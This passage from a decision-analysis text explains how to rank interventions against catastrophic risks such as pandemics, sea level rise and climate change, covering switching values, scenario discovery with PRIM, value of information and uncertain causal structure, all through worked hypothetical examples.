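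Diversification can also increase the expected reduction, partly because of diminishing returns. If the first $100 million spent on P removes 12 chances in a million and the second removes 6, while the first $100 million spent on Q removes 8, a government with $200 million should buy some of each.

The other reason is overlap. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards both fail, and one intervention is available for each. Each intervention has a 50% chance of making its safeguard perfect and otherwise does nothing. If the two interventions rely on the same assumption, they succeed or fail together, so buying both leaves half of the risk on average, the same as buying one. If their chances of success are independent, buying both leaves a quarter of the risk on average. If one works exactly when the other doesn't, buying both eliminates the risk. With safeguards like these, choosing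 interventions that rely on different assumptions lowers the probability of catastrophe, so even a decision maker who cares only about expected value should do it.

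## Finding which uncertainties decide the choice

Once the analyst has a recommended intervention or portfolio, the next step is to find which uncertainties could change the recommendation. Usually only a few can. In the pandemic case, the chance of a release affects the total risk more than any other parameter, but changing it does not change the ranking of the interventions, as the first section showed. Research on that number would help someone decide how much to spend on pandemics, but not which interventions to buy.

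### Switching values

A parameter's *switching value* is the value at which the best intervention changes. To find it, the analyst sets the leader's result equal to its rival's and solves for the parameter. With the original single estimates, laboratory safety removes 1.5 chances in a million per million dollars and surveillance removes 1.0. If laboratory safety cuts releases by a fraction *e*, the two tie when

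*e* × 1,000 ÷ 200 = 1.0, so *e* = 20%.

The same calculation for the other parameters, changing one at a time, gives this:

| Parameter | Estimate | Experts' range | Laboratory safety loses the lead if the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety, effect | 30% | 10 to 50% | below 20% |
| Laboratory safety, cost | $200 million | $100 to $400 million | above $300 million |
| Surveillance, effect | 50% | 25 to 75% | above 75% |
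| Surveillance, cost | $500 million | $300 to $800 million | below $333 million |
| Vaccine reserve, effect | 40% | 10 to 70% | never |
| Vaccine reserve, cost | $1,000 million | $500 million to $2 billion | below $267 million |
| Chance of a release | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | never |

Three of the five switching values fall inside the experts' ranges, and a fourth is at the edge of one. It is also easier for an expert to judge whether the effect is above 20% than to estimate its size.

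Sometimes the choice depends on a parameter that nobody has estimated directly. In the version of the case with two routes to a release, laboratory safety prevents a third of accidental releases and no deliberate ones, so it beats surveillance only if accidents make up more than about 60% of releases. Experts who disagree tenfold about how often viruses get out may still agree on whether the share of accidents is above 60%.

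### Combinations that single tests miss

The table varies only one parameter at a time, so it can miss the effect of several changing together. In the table, no value in the experts' ranges for the vaccine reserve's effect or cost puts the reserve first. But if the reserve cuts international failures by 65% and costs $600 million, while laboratory safety cuts releases by 25% and costs $280 million, the reserve scores 1.08, surveillance 1.0 and laboratory safety 0.89. All four values are within their ranges, and none of the four changes would have moved laboratory safety out of first place on its own.

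One-at-a-time tests vary each parameter while holding the others at their starting estimates, so they miss the effects of changing several parameters together. For seven parameters, testing both ends of each range this way takes 14 runs. Testing every combination of ends takes 128 and still leaves out the middle of the ranges. The sampled parameter sets already contain thousands of combinations, so the analyst can search them for those that change which intervention ranks first.

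### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built a whole procedure around this kind of search and called it *Robust Decision Making*. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, contrasts it with the usual order of work, in which the parties first agree on assumptions and then rank the options. Robust Decision Making starts from the options and postpones any agreement on assumptions until the parties can see which ones matter:

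1. *Frame the decision.* The parties set out their goals, the uncertainties, the available actions and one or more candidate strategies.
2. *Run the candidates.* The analyst computes how each one performs in hundreds or thousands of parameter sets.
3. *Find the conditions for failure.* A statistical search of the results, called *scenario discovery*, looks for a short description of the sets in which a candidate misses its goals.
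4. *Compare the trade-offs.* The parties ask how likely those conditions would have to be before another strategy became the better choice.
5. *Revise and repeat.* They design strategies that cope better with the conditions they have found, and run those too.

Lempert, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller followed most of these steps in a 2012 study of the Port of Los Angeles. The port upgrades each container terminal every few decades and can cheaply harden it against extreme sea level rise during the upgrade, but hardening it at any other time costs much more. The researchers treated the costs and the discount rate as known. For ordinary sea level rise, they used a probability distribution fitted to past trends. They did not assign probabilities to five other parameters: when an abrupt rise might begin, how fast it would be, how much storminess would increase, how long the terminal would stay in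 use, and how much flooding the managers would tolerate. They drew 500 sets of values for these five parameters by Latin hypercube sampling and, within each set, averaged over the uncertainty in ordinary sea level rise.

Hardening paid for itself in about a third of the sets. In the scenario discovery analysis, three conditions together best distinguished those sets from the rest: sea level rose abruptly and soon, storminess increased markedly, and the terminal stayed in use for at least 50 years. The tolerance for flooding mattered less.

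A third of the sets is not a one-in-three chance, because the researchers had spread the sets evenly over ranges that nobody could weight. Instead they computed a switching value for the probability of the whole scenario. If hardening saves *G* on average when the scenario occurs and loses *L* on average when it doesn't, it is worth buying when the probability exceeds

*L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

This threshold came to 7%, which means that the average saving was about 13 times the average loss. Two expert assessments put the chance of the sea level condition at 14 to 16%, so the other two conditions would need a joint probability of 44 to 50% to reach the threshold. (Lempert gives roughly 67%, which doesn't follow from his other figures.) Either figure looks too high, because the port had never kept a terminal in use for that long and the existing studies gave little support for so large an increase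 in storminess. Lempert concludes that the port could reasonably decline to harden this terminal, even at 1% of the cost of the upgrade.

The threshold still depends on a judgement about weights, because *G* and *L* are averages over the sampled sets inside and outside the scenario, and the researchers weighted those sets equally. If the worst sea level rise is much less likely than the mildest rise that qualifies, *G* is too high and the true threshold is above 7%, which would strengthen the case against hardening.

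In the pandemic case, revising the strategy can make the dispute over the mix of accidental and deliberate releases matter much less, even if it remains unresolved. Laboratory safety fails when most releases are deliberate, so a planner might split its $200 million between a smaller laboratory programme and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If the two halves prevent a quarter of accidents and a quarter of deliberate releases, the package removes about 250 chances in a million whatever the mix, or 1.25 per million dollars. That is better than surveillance at every mix. Laboratory safety alone is still better than the package if accidents make up more than 75% of releases, but its advantage is at most 0.42 per million dollars, and it can be worse by as much as 1.25.

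### PRIM on a hundred parameter sets

Scenario discovery usually relies on an algorithm called *PRIM*, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It looks for a "box", meaning a set of upper and lower limits on a few parameters, that contains a high concentration of the parameter sets the analyst is interested in. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, define two measures of how good a box is:

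- *Coverage* is the fraction of all the sets of interest that lie inside the box.
- *Density* is the fraction of the sets inside the box that are of interest.

Shrinking a box from one that contains everything to a tiny one around a single set of interest raises its density from poor to perfect but reduces its coverage from perfect to almost none.

In a version of the earlier two-route pandemic case with only two uncertain parameters, laboratory safety prevents 10 to 50% of accidents, and accidents make up 0 to 100% of releases. Dividing each range into ten equal steps and using the midpoints gives a grid of 100 parameter sets. Laboratory safety beats surveillance in 29 of them. These 29 are the sets of interest here because they are fewer and easier to describe than the other 71.

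PRIM starts with a box around all 100 sets. At each step it tries removing a thin slice from the top or bottom of each parameter's range, and keeps the removal that leaves the highest density. Here a slice is one step of the grid. The lowest effects and the lowest accident shares contain no wins at all, so they go first. If PRIM breaks the opening tie by starting with the effect, it peels away three slices of low effects and then four of low accident shares without losing a win. After that, every cut costs something:

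| Limits of the box | Sets inside | Wins inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 29 | 29% | 100% |
| Effect above 22%, accidents above 40% | 42 | 29 | 69% | 100% |
| Effect above 22%, accidents above 50% | 35 | 28 | 80% | 97% |
| Effect above 22%, accidents above 60% | 28 | 25 | 89% | 86% |
| Effect above 26%, accidents above 60% | 24 | 23 | 96% | 79% |
| Effect above 30%, accidents above 60% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 69% |

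The algorithm leaves the choice among these boxes to the analyst. An analyst who wants a safe condition for buying laboratory safety would pick the last row, and one who wants to avoid missing good opportunities would pick the second or third. PRIM also has a "pasting" stage, which tests whether putting slices back would improve the final box, but in this case it wouldn't.

Analysts also weigh how easily people can understand the box, usually by counting the parameters it restricts. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, applies PRIM to a model of a US renewable energy policy with nine uncertain parameters. Of 882 runs, 89 were of interest because their costs were unacceptably high. The first box had a density of 100% but a coverage of only 51%, and it restricted six of the nine parameters, which is more conditions than most officials could keep in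 mind at once.

PRIM can also remove too much data at once. When a parameter is a category, such as which of three viruses escapes, PRIM can only remove a whole category, which may be a large part of the data. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen illustrate this with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest. Under the simplest rule, based only on the density of runs of interest among those that remain, PRIM discards an entire category, including five runs of interest. If the gain in density is divided by the number of runs removed, PRIM takes a thin slice of the other parameter instead.

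The sides of a box are straight and parallel to the axes, but real boundaries are often slanted or curved. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes ways around this, including a version of PRIM that first rotates the data, which makes the results somewhat harder to interpret. The paper also tests a newer method that can cut at an angle and finds that it did not outperform PRIM or CART, an older method that splits the data into a tree of cases. In the pandemic grid, laboratory safety wins when the effect multiplied by the accident share exceeds 20%. That boundary is a curve, so no box can fit it exactly. An analyst who notices this can give PRIM the product as an extra parameter, and a single limit on that parameter then separates wins from failures perfectly. A few such combinations, suggested by the structure of the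 fault tree, are worth trying before a more sophisticated algorithm.

The 89% density in the fourth row means that laboratory safety wins at 25 of the 28 grid points in that box. This figure is easy to misread as the probability that laboratory safety wins. If the experts thought high accident shares unlikely, they would have to reweight the points before estimating that probability.

### The expected value of perfect information

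Scenario discovery identifies the conditions that matter. Whether to pay for research on them is a further question, and decision analysts answer it with the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI), which is how much better the expected result would be if the decision maker learned the truth before choosing. With *r*(*i*, *s*) for the result of intervention *i* in parameter set *s*, and E for the weighted average over sets,

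EVPI = E[max over *i* of *r*(*i*, *s*)] − max over *i* of E[*r*(*i*, *s*)].

The four-intervention table from the discussion of robustness criteria has everything needed. Without research, the best choice by expected value is A, which removes 8 chances in a million. With perfect information, the government would buy A in set 1 and remove 30, and buy D in each of the others and remove 9. The average is (30 + 9 + 9 + 9) ÷ 4 = 14.25, so

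EVPI = 14.25 − 8 = 6.25 chances in a million.

This is also A's average regret, since regret in a given set is what knowing the truth would have saved. To convert it to money, the analyst needs to know how much risk the same money could remove elsewhere. If other measures remove one chance in a million for every $20 million, perfect information is worth up to $125 million. No study gives perfect information, so the EVPI is the most a study could be worth, and a research proposal that costs more should be turned down without further analysis.

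### Single parameters and imperfect studies

Research usually settles one question rather than all of them. For a single parameter, the analyst groups the parameter sets by its value, finds the intervention with the best average in each group, and averages those results. Imagine that the four sets come from two yes-or-no questions:

| | Second answer yes | Second answer no |
|---|---|---|
| First answer yes | Set 1 | Set 2 |
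| First answer no | Set 3 | Set 4 |

If the first answer is yes, A is best, with an average of (30 + 1) ÷ 2 = 15.5. If it is no, D is best, with 9. The mean is 12.25, so the answer to the first question is worth 4.25. The answer to the second is also worth 4.25, by the same arithmetic. The two values add up to 8.5, more than the 6.25 that both answers are worth together, because their benefits overlap. Once the government knows the first answer, the second adds only 2.

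Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a vaccine removes 10 chances in a million if its design matches the virus and nothing if it doesn't, while a rival intervention always removes 6. Either of two designs might turn out to work in practice, with equal probability, and either of two viruses is equally likely, with each design matching one virus. Knowing only the design or only the virus leaves the chance of a match at one half, so the vaccine still averages 5 and the rival is still better. Each piece of information is therefore worth nothing by itself, and an analyst who valued parameters one at a time would cancel both studies. But knowing both is worth 2, because the government would buy the vaccine when the design and virus match and the rival when they don't.

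For an imperfect study, the analyst works out what the decision maker would believe after each possible finding. Suppose a study reports whether set 1 is the true one and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The probability that it reports "set 1" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. That finding raises the probability of set 1 from 25% to 57%, and A remains the best choice. The opposite finding lowers it to 8%, and D becomes the best choice. Across the four combinations of true set and finding, the expected reduction is 11.5, so the study is worth 3.5, a little over half of what perfect information is worth.

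A less accurate study can be worth nothing. If this one were right less than about 55% of the time, the government would buy A whatever the study found.

### Barrett's formula for the value of research

Barrett wanted a value of information in dollars that would not require anyone to price a catastrophe. His idea is to let the cost of research count as part of the cost of reducing the risk. The most that research can be worth is then the amount *w* that brings cost-effectiveness back down to where it was without research. Let *r*₀ and *c*₀ be the risk reduction and cost of the option chosen without research, and *r*₁ and *c*₁ those of the option chosen with it. His starting condition is

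E[*r*₀ ÷ *c*₀] = E[*r*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *w*)].

He then takes the expectations through the quotients,

E[*r*₀] ÷ E[*c*₀] = E[*r*₁] ÷ (E[*c*₁] + E[*w*]),

and ends with

E[*w*] = E[*c*₀*r*₁ ÷ *r*₀ − *c*₁].

For the choice between tracking asteroids and stockpiling food, he reports $2 billion with nuclear war in scope and $400 million without it.

He justifies the middle line by assuming that risk levels and costs are uncorrelated. That would let him split the mean of a product, but not the mean of a quotient whose denominator varies, as the earlier example with costs of 1 and 9 showed. The step would still be unjustified if every option had a known price. After research, the decision maker picks the expensive option when it will remove a lot of risk and the cheap one when it won't, so *r*₁ and *c*₁ vary together. The last line then moves a ratio of averages back inside a single average, which is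 unjustified for the same reason.

A small example shows how much this matters. A large programme costs 100 and a small one costs 1. In one state of the world the large programme removes 300 units of risk, in the other only 20, and the states are equally likely. The small programme always removes 1. Without research, the large one has the better mean cost-effectiveness, 1.6 against 1. With perfect information, the decision maker would buy the large programme in the first state and the small one in the second. Here is what each line gives for the value of research:

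| Version | Value of research |
|---|---|
| Starting condition, solved directly | 2.6 |
| Middle line | 43.6 |
| Final formula | 2.0 |

The same thing happens in the asteroid example. When nuclear war is included, Barrett's distributions give research a value of very roughly $300 billion by the middle line, compared with his published figure of $2 billion. The value is this high because, in about a fifth of cases, research would let the decision maker avoid buying an $1,800 billion stockpile with little loss of protection.

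The $400 million figure is also fragile because it may depend on very few rounds. He describes using each round's sampled values directly in the formula, in which case a round contributes only if research changes the choice. Without nuclear war, food beats tracking in only about ten of the 10,000 rounds, so those ten would account for the entire $400 million.

Research has no value for the choice if the same option is best whatever the research finds. Barrett reads his formula as implying that such research can still be worth paying for, but this is an artefact. If a single programme costs 100 and removes either 10 or 30 units of risk, and there is no alternative, research has no decision to improve. Yet the final formula gives it a value of 33 if the computer draws the values before and after research separately. Research could still help to decide how much of an option to buy, but then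 the different amounts are separate options and belong in the list.

His two results therefore shouldn't set a research budget. To fix this, the analyst has to specify what unspent money would achieve elsewhere. For each parameter set, the analyst takes the intervention's risk reduction, subtracts the reduction its cost could have bought elsewhere, and applies the ordinary EVPI formula to the difference. If a unit of money buys 0.5 units of risk reduction elsewhere, perfect information in the small example is worth 30.5. If it buys only 0.1, the information is worth nothing, because the large programme is the better choice in both states. A formula that omits the alternative use of the money can't give the right value. This method still avoids putting a price on civilization, which was the aim.

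Barrett suggests starting with a broad, shallow model of all the risks and interventions, with only rough bounds on the numbers, and using the value of information to decide which part to study in depth next. This suggestion doesn't depend on the formula.

### Acting, studying or both

All of these calculations assume that research takes no time. Barrett leaves timing out of his model but notes that, for many risks, intervening earlier removes more of the risk over a century. The risk borne during a study should therefore be counted against the study's benefits.

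To account for delay, assume that the results in the four-intervention table accrue evenly over thirty years and that the study that is right 80% of the time takes several years. A government that waits for the study loses the protection it would have had in those years. If it pays for interventions year by year and can cancel them freely, it can instead run A during the study and switch to D afterwards if the findings favour D.

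| Length of study | Buy A and never study | Wait, then choose | Run A during the study, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| 5 years | 8 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| 10 years | 8 | 7.7 | 10.3 |

Waiting for the study is better than acting without it only if the study takes less than about nine years. That limit is much shorter if the danger is concentrated in the near future. If half of the avoidable risk fell within the first five years, a government that waited five years would remove only 5.75 chances in a million and would do better to buy A at once. Waiting is also less valuable if the study is paid for from the same budget. If the study cost a tenth of that budget and effects were proportional to spending, a two-year wait would remove 9.7 chances in a million instead of 10.7.

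Running A during the study does best in every row, but it requires a decision that the government can reverse. The government can't cancel a vaccine factory or a treaty halfway and get its money back, so for such interventions it has to choose between the first two columns. Studying first makes the most sense when the study is short, its findings could plausibly change the choice, and little of the risk falls during the study. If no plausible finding would change what the government buys, it should act without studying first.

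A government choosing a portfolio can buy the core interventions, which belong in every undominated portfolio, and study only the borderline ones. Some interventions also produce information. Better surveillance records how often local authorities contain an outbreak, a number the pandemic model lacks, so buying surveillance first may be cheaper than commissioning a study.

The government may also be unable to choose when to act. The Port of Los Angeles can cheaply harden a terminal against sea level rise only during an upgrade. If a study of sea level rise finished a year after the upgrade, the port would have to pay far more for hardening or wait decades for the next upgrade.

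## When the causal structure is uncertain or changes

Barrett and Baum marked two gates "AND/OR?" in ASI-PATH, their fault tree for a takeover by artificial superintelligence. Both gates concern human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. The upper gate joins the failure of measures the designers build in before launch with the failure of measures people take while the AI is improving itself. If either kind of measure could make the goals safe on its own, the attempt fails only when both fail, so the gate is an AND. But people may be able to correct an AI during self-improvement only if its designers made it open to correction. In that case both kinds of measure have to work, so the gate is an OR. The same question arises at the lower gate for four types of built-in measure, including safe goals and stable goals.

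Even if every failure probability were known precisely, not knowing the gates would leave the overall probability of failure uncertain. Suppose each of the four built-in types fails half the time, the measures during self-improvement also fail half the time, and all these failures are independent. The whole attempt then fails with a probability of 3% if both gates are AND and 97% if both are OR. If one gate is AND and the other is OR, the probability is 47% or 53%, depending on which is which.

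### An unknown gate and the choice of intervention

In a smaller case, two safeguards fail independently, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, but nobody knows whether catastrophe requires both failures or only one. Intervention G lowers the first probability to 0.1. Intervention H costs the same and lowers the second to 0.3.

| Option | Risk under AND | Risk reduction under AND | Risk under OR | Risk reduction under OR |
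|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | – |
| G | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| H | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Improving one safeguard helps only when the other fails under an AND gate, and only when the other works under an OR gate. G improves the first safeguard, and the second is equally likely to fail or work, so G removes the same amount of risk under either gate. H improves the second safeguard, and the first works 80% of the time, so H removes four times as much risk under OR as under AND.

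If *p* is the probability that the gate is an AND, the expected risk reduction is 0.05 for G and

0.04*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 − 0.12*p*

for H. H is better unless *p* is above 11/12, or about 92%. Minimax regret also favours H. Choosing H means a regret of 0.01 under AND and none under OR, while choosing G means none under AND and 0.11 under OR. The worst-case rule, applied to risk reductions, selects G, because H could remove as little as 0.04.

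An analyst who had settled on one gate could not discover the problem by sampling. If the first failure probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6, and G cuts the first by 50% while H cuts the second by 40%, then G is best for every possible parameter set in the AND tree and H is best for every one in the OR tree. An analyst using either tree would report a share best of 1 and conclude that the uncertainty had no effect on the choice. Switching values and the value of information would not reveal the problem either, because the gate is not one of the tree's parameters.

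### Weighting the structures or keeping them apart

Barrett and Baum compare an uncertain gate to an uncertain parameter, and suggest coding every combination of AND and OR, perhaps with a probability for each. Two uncertain gates give four trees, and ten would give 1,024. An analyst can first check whether the doubt about a gate comes from an event missing from the model. Barrett and Baum note that if the AI improves itself very fast, people may have no chance to intervene during the process, and the outcome then depends entirely on what the designers built in. Adding the speed of self-improvement to the tree would turn part of the doubt about the gate into doubt about a probability.

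The analyst can draw a structure for each row of the sampling table before drawing the parameters. *YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026), a proposal for software that turns a verbal description of a problem into a plan, uses a version of this method. Each draw has a small probability of replacing the assumed form of a relationship with an alternative. In a controlled test with a wrong starting model, this cut average regret by more than 90% compared with a plan made from single estimates. Mishra designed both the method and the test, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other problems. The method also requires someone to supply the alternative forms.

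Many analysts use only the most plausible structure. If the gate has a 60% chance of being an AND, this means choosing G, for an expected reduction of 0.05. Weighting both structures by their probabilities means choosing H, for an expected reduction of 0.088. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) proves that such weighting gives the best decisions on average if the process that generated the data is among the candidate models. Weighting may no longer be optimal if that assumption fails, and nobody building a catastrophe model can be sure that it holds.

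Weighting the models also requires some basis for choosing the weights. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers weight models by their predictive skill and get better-calibrated forecasts than the unweighted models give. Forecasters can measure that skill because they can compare their models with the weather every day, but nobody has the record of predicted and actual catastrophes needed to weight models of catastrophic risk in the same way.

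Near misses sometimes provide evidence on structure. If exactly one safeguard failed and no catastrophe followed, the gate was not an OR. One such well-documented case would settle the matter, as long as the structure has not changed since. Cases in which both safeguards worked provide no evidence about the gate, however many there are. Learning the structure may not be worth much, though. If AND and OR are equally likely, it is worth 0.005, because the government would otherwise buy H and lose only 0.01 if that turned out to be wrong. The value peaks at about 0.009, when the probability of AND is 11/12.

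An analyst who cannot defend any weights can keep the structures separate and compare regrets across them, as in the table. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes an intermediate method that Giacomini and Kitagawa developed in 2021. It uses a probability distribution for the quantities that data can determine, and a worst case for the part of the structure that data cannot. A variant uses worst-case regret instead. In the example, records might support distributions for the two failure probabilities but give no information about the gate. The analyst would then average over the failure probabilities and take the worst case over the gates.

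Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can give very different estimates of the damage and still agree that intervention A is better than B, and B better than C. They think such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate damage estimates. Agreement is good evidence for a ranking when the models differ in the assumptions that could affect it. If five teams copied their list of routes to catastrophe from the same source, their agreement does not protect against a route missing from that source.

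### Routes missing from every tree

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction for the possibility that a risk estimate rests on a mistake. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*A*) × P(*X* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*X* given not *A*).

A published estimate gives only P(*X* given *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the estimate is sound. In their example, that probability is one in a billion. They suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

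This affects the choice of intervention as well as the total. Eliminating all of the modelled risk would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion, while removing only 1% of the risk in the second term would lower it by ten in a billion.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. The correction makes little difference when the modelled probability is as high as 10%.

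To judge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite research on retracted biomedical papers. It put the retraction rate at between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They also divide soundness into three parts, so that

P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

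The last factor, calculation mistakes, is unrelated to causal structure but can be the easiest to underestimate. One rough estimate is one mistake per thousand simple calculations, based partly on the fact that hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. At that rate, a model with a hundred separate calculations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake.

A missing route can change a ranking even when the modelled risk is not tiny. In the pandemic case, suppose there is a 90% chance that the tree is complete and the risk is 1,000 in a million, and a 10% chance that the tree leaves out a source of dangerous viruses and the risk is 11,000 in a million. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 11,000 = 2,000 in a million. Laboratory safety does not reduce the extra risk from the missing source, but we assume that surveillance and the vaccine reserve reduce it by the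 same percentages as before.

| Intervention | Reduction (in a million), listed routes | Per $1 million | Reduction (in a million), with missing source | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety | 300 | 1.5 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Outbreak surveillance | 500 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Vaccine reserve | 400 | 0.4 | 800 | 0.8 |

Surveillance now ranks first. But nobody can estimate the 10% or the 11,000 with any confidence, and an advocate of surveillance could choose values that favour it. It is safer to report the switching value. Surveillance overtakes laboratory safety if missing sources add more than 500 in a million to the risk on average, which is half of the modelled risk. The experts can then discuss whether their list is likely to be that incomplete. They should also ask whether surveillance would work against an unfamiliar virus, since an intervention designed for the listed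 routes may do less against others.

Jackson and colleagues regard many current models of AI risk as lower bounds because the models cover only some of the possible scenarios. They consider such models poorly suited to setting safety thresholds but still useful for comparing interventions. As the pandemic case shows, such a comparison is reliable only if the interventions' relative performance would be about the same in the missing scenarios.

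### A hundred climate-economy models

The largest recent test of regret across rival structures comes from climate policy. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 models from published parts:

| Part of the model | Number of versions | How the versions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 5 | Population, economic growth and emissions without new policies |
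| Climate | 2 | How temperature responds to emissions |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 2 | Whether net removal of CO₂ from the air becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100 |
| Damage | 5 | How much warming harms the economy |

For each model, they found the path of emission cuts up to 2300 that gave the highest expected welfare, averaging over the model's uncertain parameters. This produced 100 candidate policies. They then ran every policy in every model and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 combinations. They assigned probabilities to the parameters within each model but not to the models themselves.

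The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero CO₂ emissions in 2050 and then quickly moves to net removal. About 80% of the candidate policies reach net zero after 2050, and 30% after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and goes as high as 5°C.

Fast cuts did well because emitting too much is a worse mistake than emitting too little. Compared with emitting about 500 billion tonnes less carbon than the best policy for a given model, emitting 500 billion tonnes more causes about four times as much regret on average, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Regret is highest when a slow policy is combined with a model in which warming permanently lowers economic growth. The main findings held when the researchers gave less weight to the distant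 future.

They also calculated the policy that maximises expected welfare when all 100 models have equal weight. It ends net emissions nearly thirty years later, and they suggest that averaging models may therefore lead to higher emissions than regret-based criteria do. That conclusion needs more support, because equal weighting would have selected a 2050 policy too if it had been limited to the same 100 candidates. They report that the candidate with the lowest *mean* regret also ends net emissions in 2050. With equal weights, that candidate must also have the highest mean welfare, because the best result in each model doesn't depend on which policy the government picks.

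Rennels and colleagues computed the later policy separately from those candidates, allowing any feasible path. Its later date must come from that freedom or from imprecise optimisation, not from a different attitude to regret. Each candidate was the best policy for one model, so none was designed as a compromise between models. A search of all feasible paths for the smallest maximum regret might also have selected a different policy.

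The results also depend on the choice of models. Two of the five damage functions come from the same survey of earlier estimates, so equal weighting counts that survey twice. Only one of the five lets warming affect growth itself, and minimax regret depends heavily on it. Both cost versions adapt the same older model and differ only in the date for net removal. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limited treatment of what cutting emissions might cost.

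### When people respond to the intervention

A causal structure that was right when the analyst drew it can become wrong because the government acts on it. Suppose the laboratory safety programme makes each dangerous experiment 30% less likely to cause a release, and laboratories respond by doing 20% more of them. The chance of a release then falls by 16% instead of 30%, since 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. The programme now removes only 0.8 chances in a million per million dollars, compared with 1.0 for surveillance. An increase of just over 14% in dangerous experiments would be enough to put surveillance ahead, and an increase of 43% would cancel the programme's whole effect.

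Economists call this *risk compensation*. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to mandatory safety features by driving more dangerously, and researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since.

Adversaries deliberately adapt to interventions. For example, a hostile group might have a 0.6 chance of obtaining a virus by ordering synthetic DNA and a 0.5 chance of stealing it from a laboratory. The group would try whichever route was more likely to work. Screening DNA orders would halve the chance of success on the first route, while better police intelligence would cut the chance on both routes by a quarter.

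| Intervention | Success by ordering | Success by theft | Reduction if the group keeps ordering | Reduction if it picks the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Screening | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Police intelligence | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Screening looks twice as good as police intelligence, but is worse once the group changes its plans. The group's response can also help the defender, since screening removes the full 0.6 if it persuades the group to give up altogether.

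Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models show one likely attack against one assumed defence, although both sides change their methods during an attack and from month to month. An analyst can add these responses to the model, for example by giving each event a separate version for each period and letting attackers react to the previous period's defences. This requires many more parameters, and there is usually little evidence for their values. An analyst can also keep the simple model and replace it often, but participants at the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up. A quicker check is to compute each intervention's result twice, once with no response and once with the strongest plausible one. If the same intervention gives the best result both times, the details of the response matter less to the choice.

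The economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument in 1976, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Economists had been estimating relationships from data gathered under past policies and using them to predict the effects of new policies. But people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change those relationships. The usual example is that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. If a government tries to exploit this by keeping inflation high, workers and firms come to expect high inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears.

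The same thing could happen to a vaccine reserve. In the pandemic case, local containment fails in 20% of releases, a figure that assumes local authorities know outside help may not arrive. The reserve lowers the probability that the international response fails from 5% to 3%. If local authorities relied on the reserve and cut their own spending, local containment might fail more often. If it failed in 33% of releases, the probability of catastrophe would be about the same as without the reserve.

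Minimax regret does not protect against this unless the analyst models the response. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on choosing policies from data, notes that the standard use of the rule implicitly assumes that the data come from the same distribution in which the policy will operate. That assumption fails when the policy itself changes behaviour.

### Which old probabilities still hold

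The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to tell which probabilities still hold after an intervention, so analysts don't have to discard everything they learned before it. He starts by distinguishing *observing* a variable's value, which gives evidence about its causes, from *setting* it, which does not. In a causal graph, he represents setting a variable by deleting the arrows into it and leaving the probability tables of all the other variables unchanged.

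Suppose that half of all outbreaks start in high-risk regions and half in low-risk ones, and that governments have mostly put surveillance where the danger is greatest:

| Region | Outbreaks covered by surveillance | Containment fails without surveillance | Containment fails with surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Low-risk | 20% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Surveillance halves the failure rate in both kinds of region. Yet in the combined records, containment fails in 17% of outbreaks with surveillance and 16% without it, because most of the outbreaks with surveillance happened in dangerous regions. An analyst who used only the combined figures would conclude that surveillance does nothing.

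To find the effect of *introducing* surveillance everywhere, the analyst keeps the failure rates for each kind of region and weights them by how common each kind is:

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

Without surveillance anywhere, the figure would be 0.25. Pearl writes this calculation as

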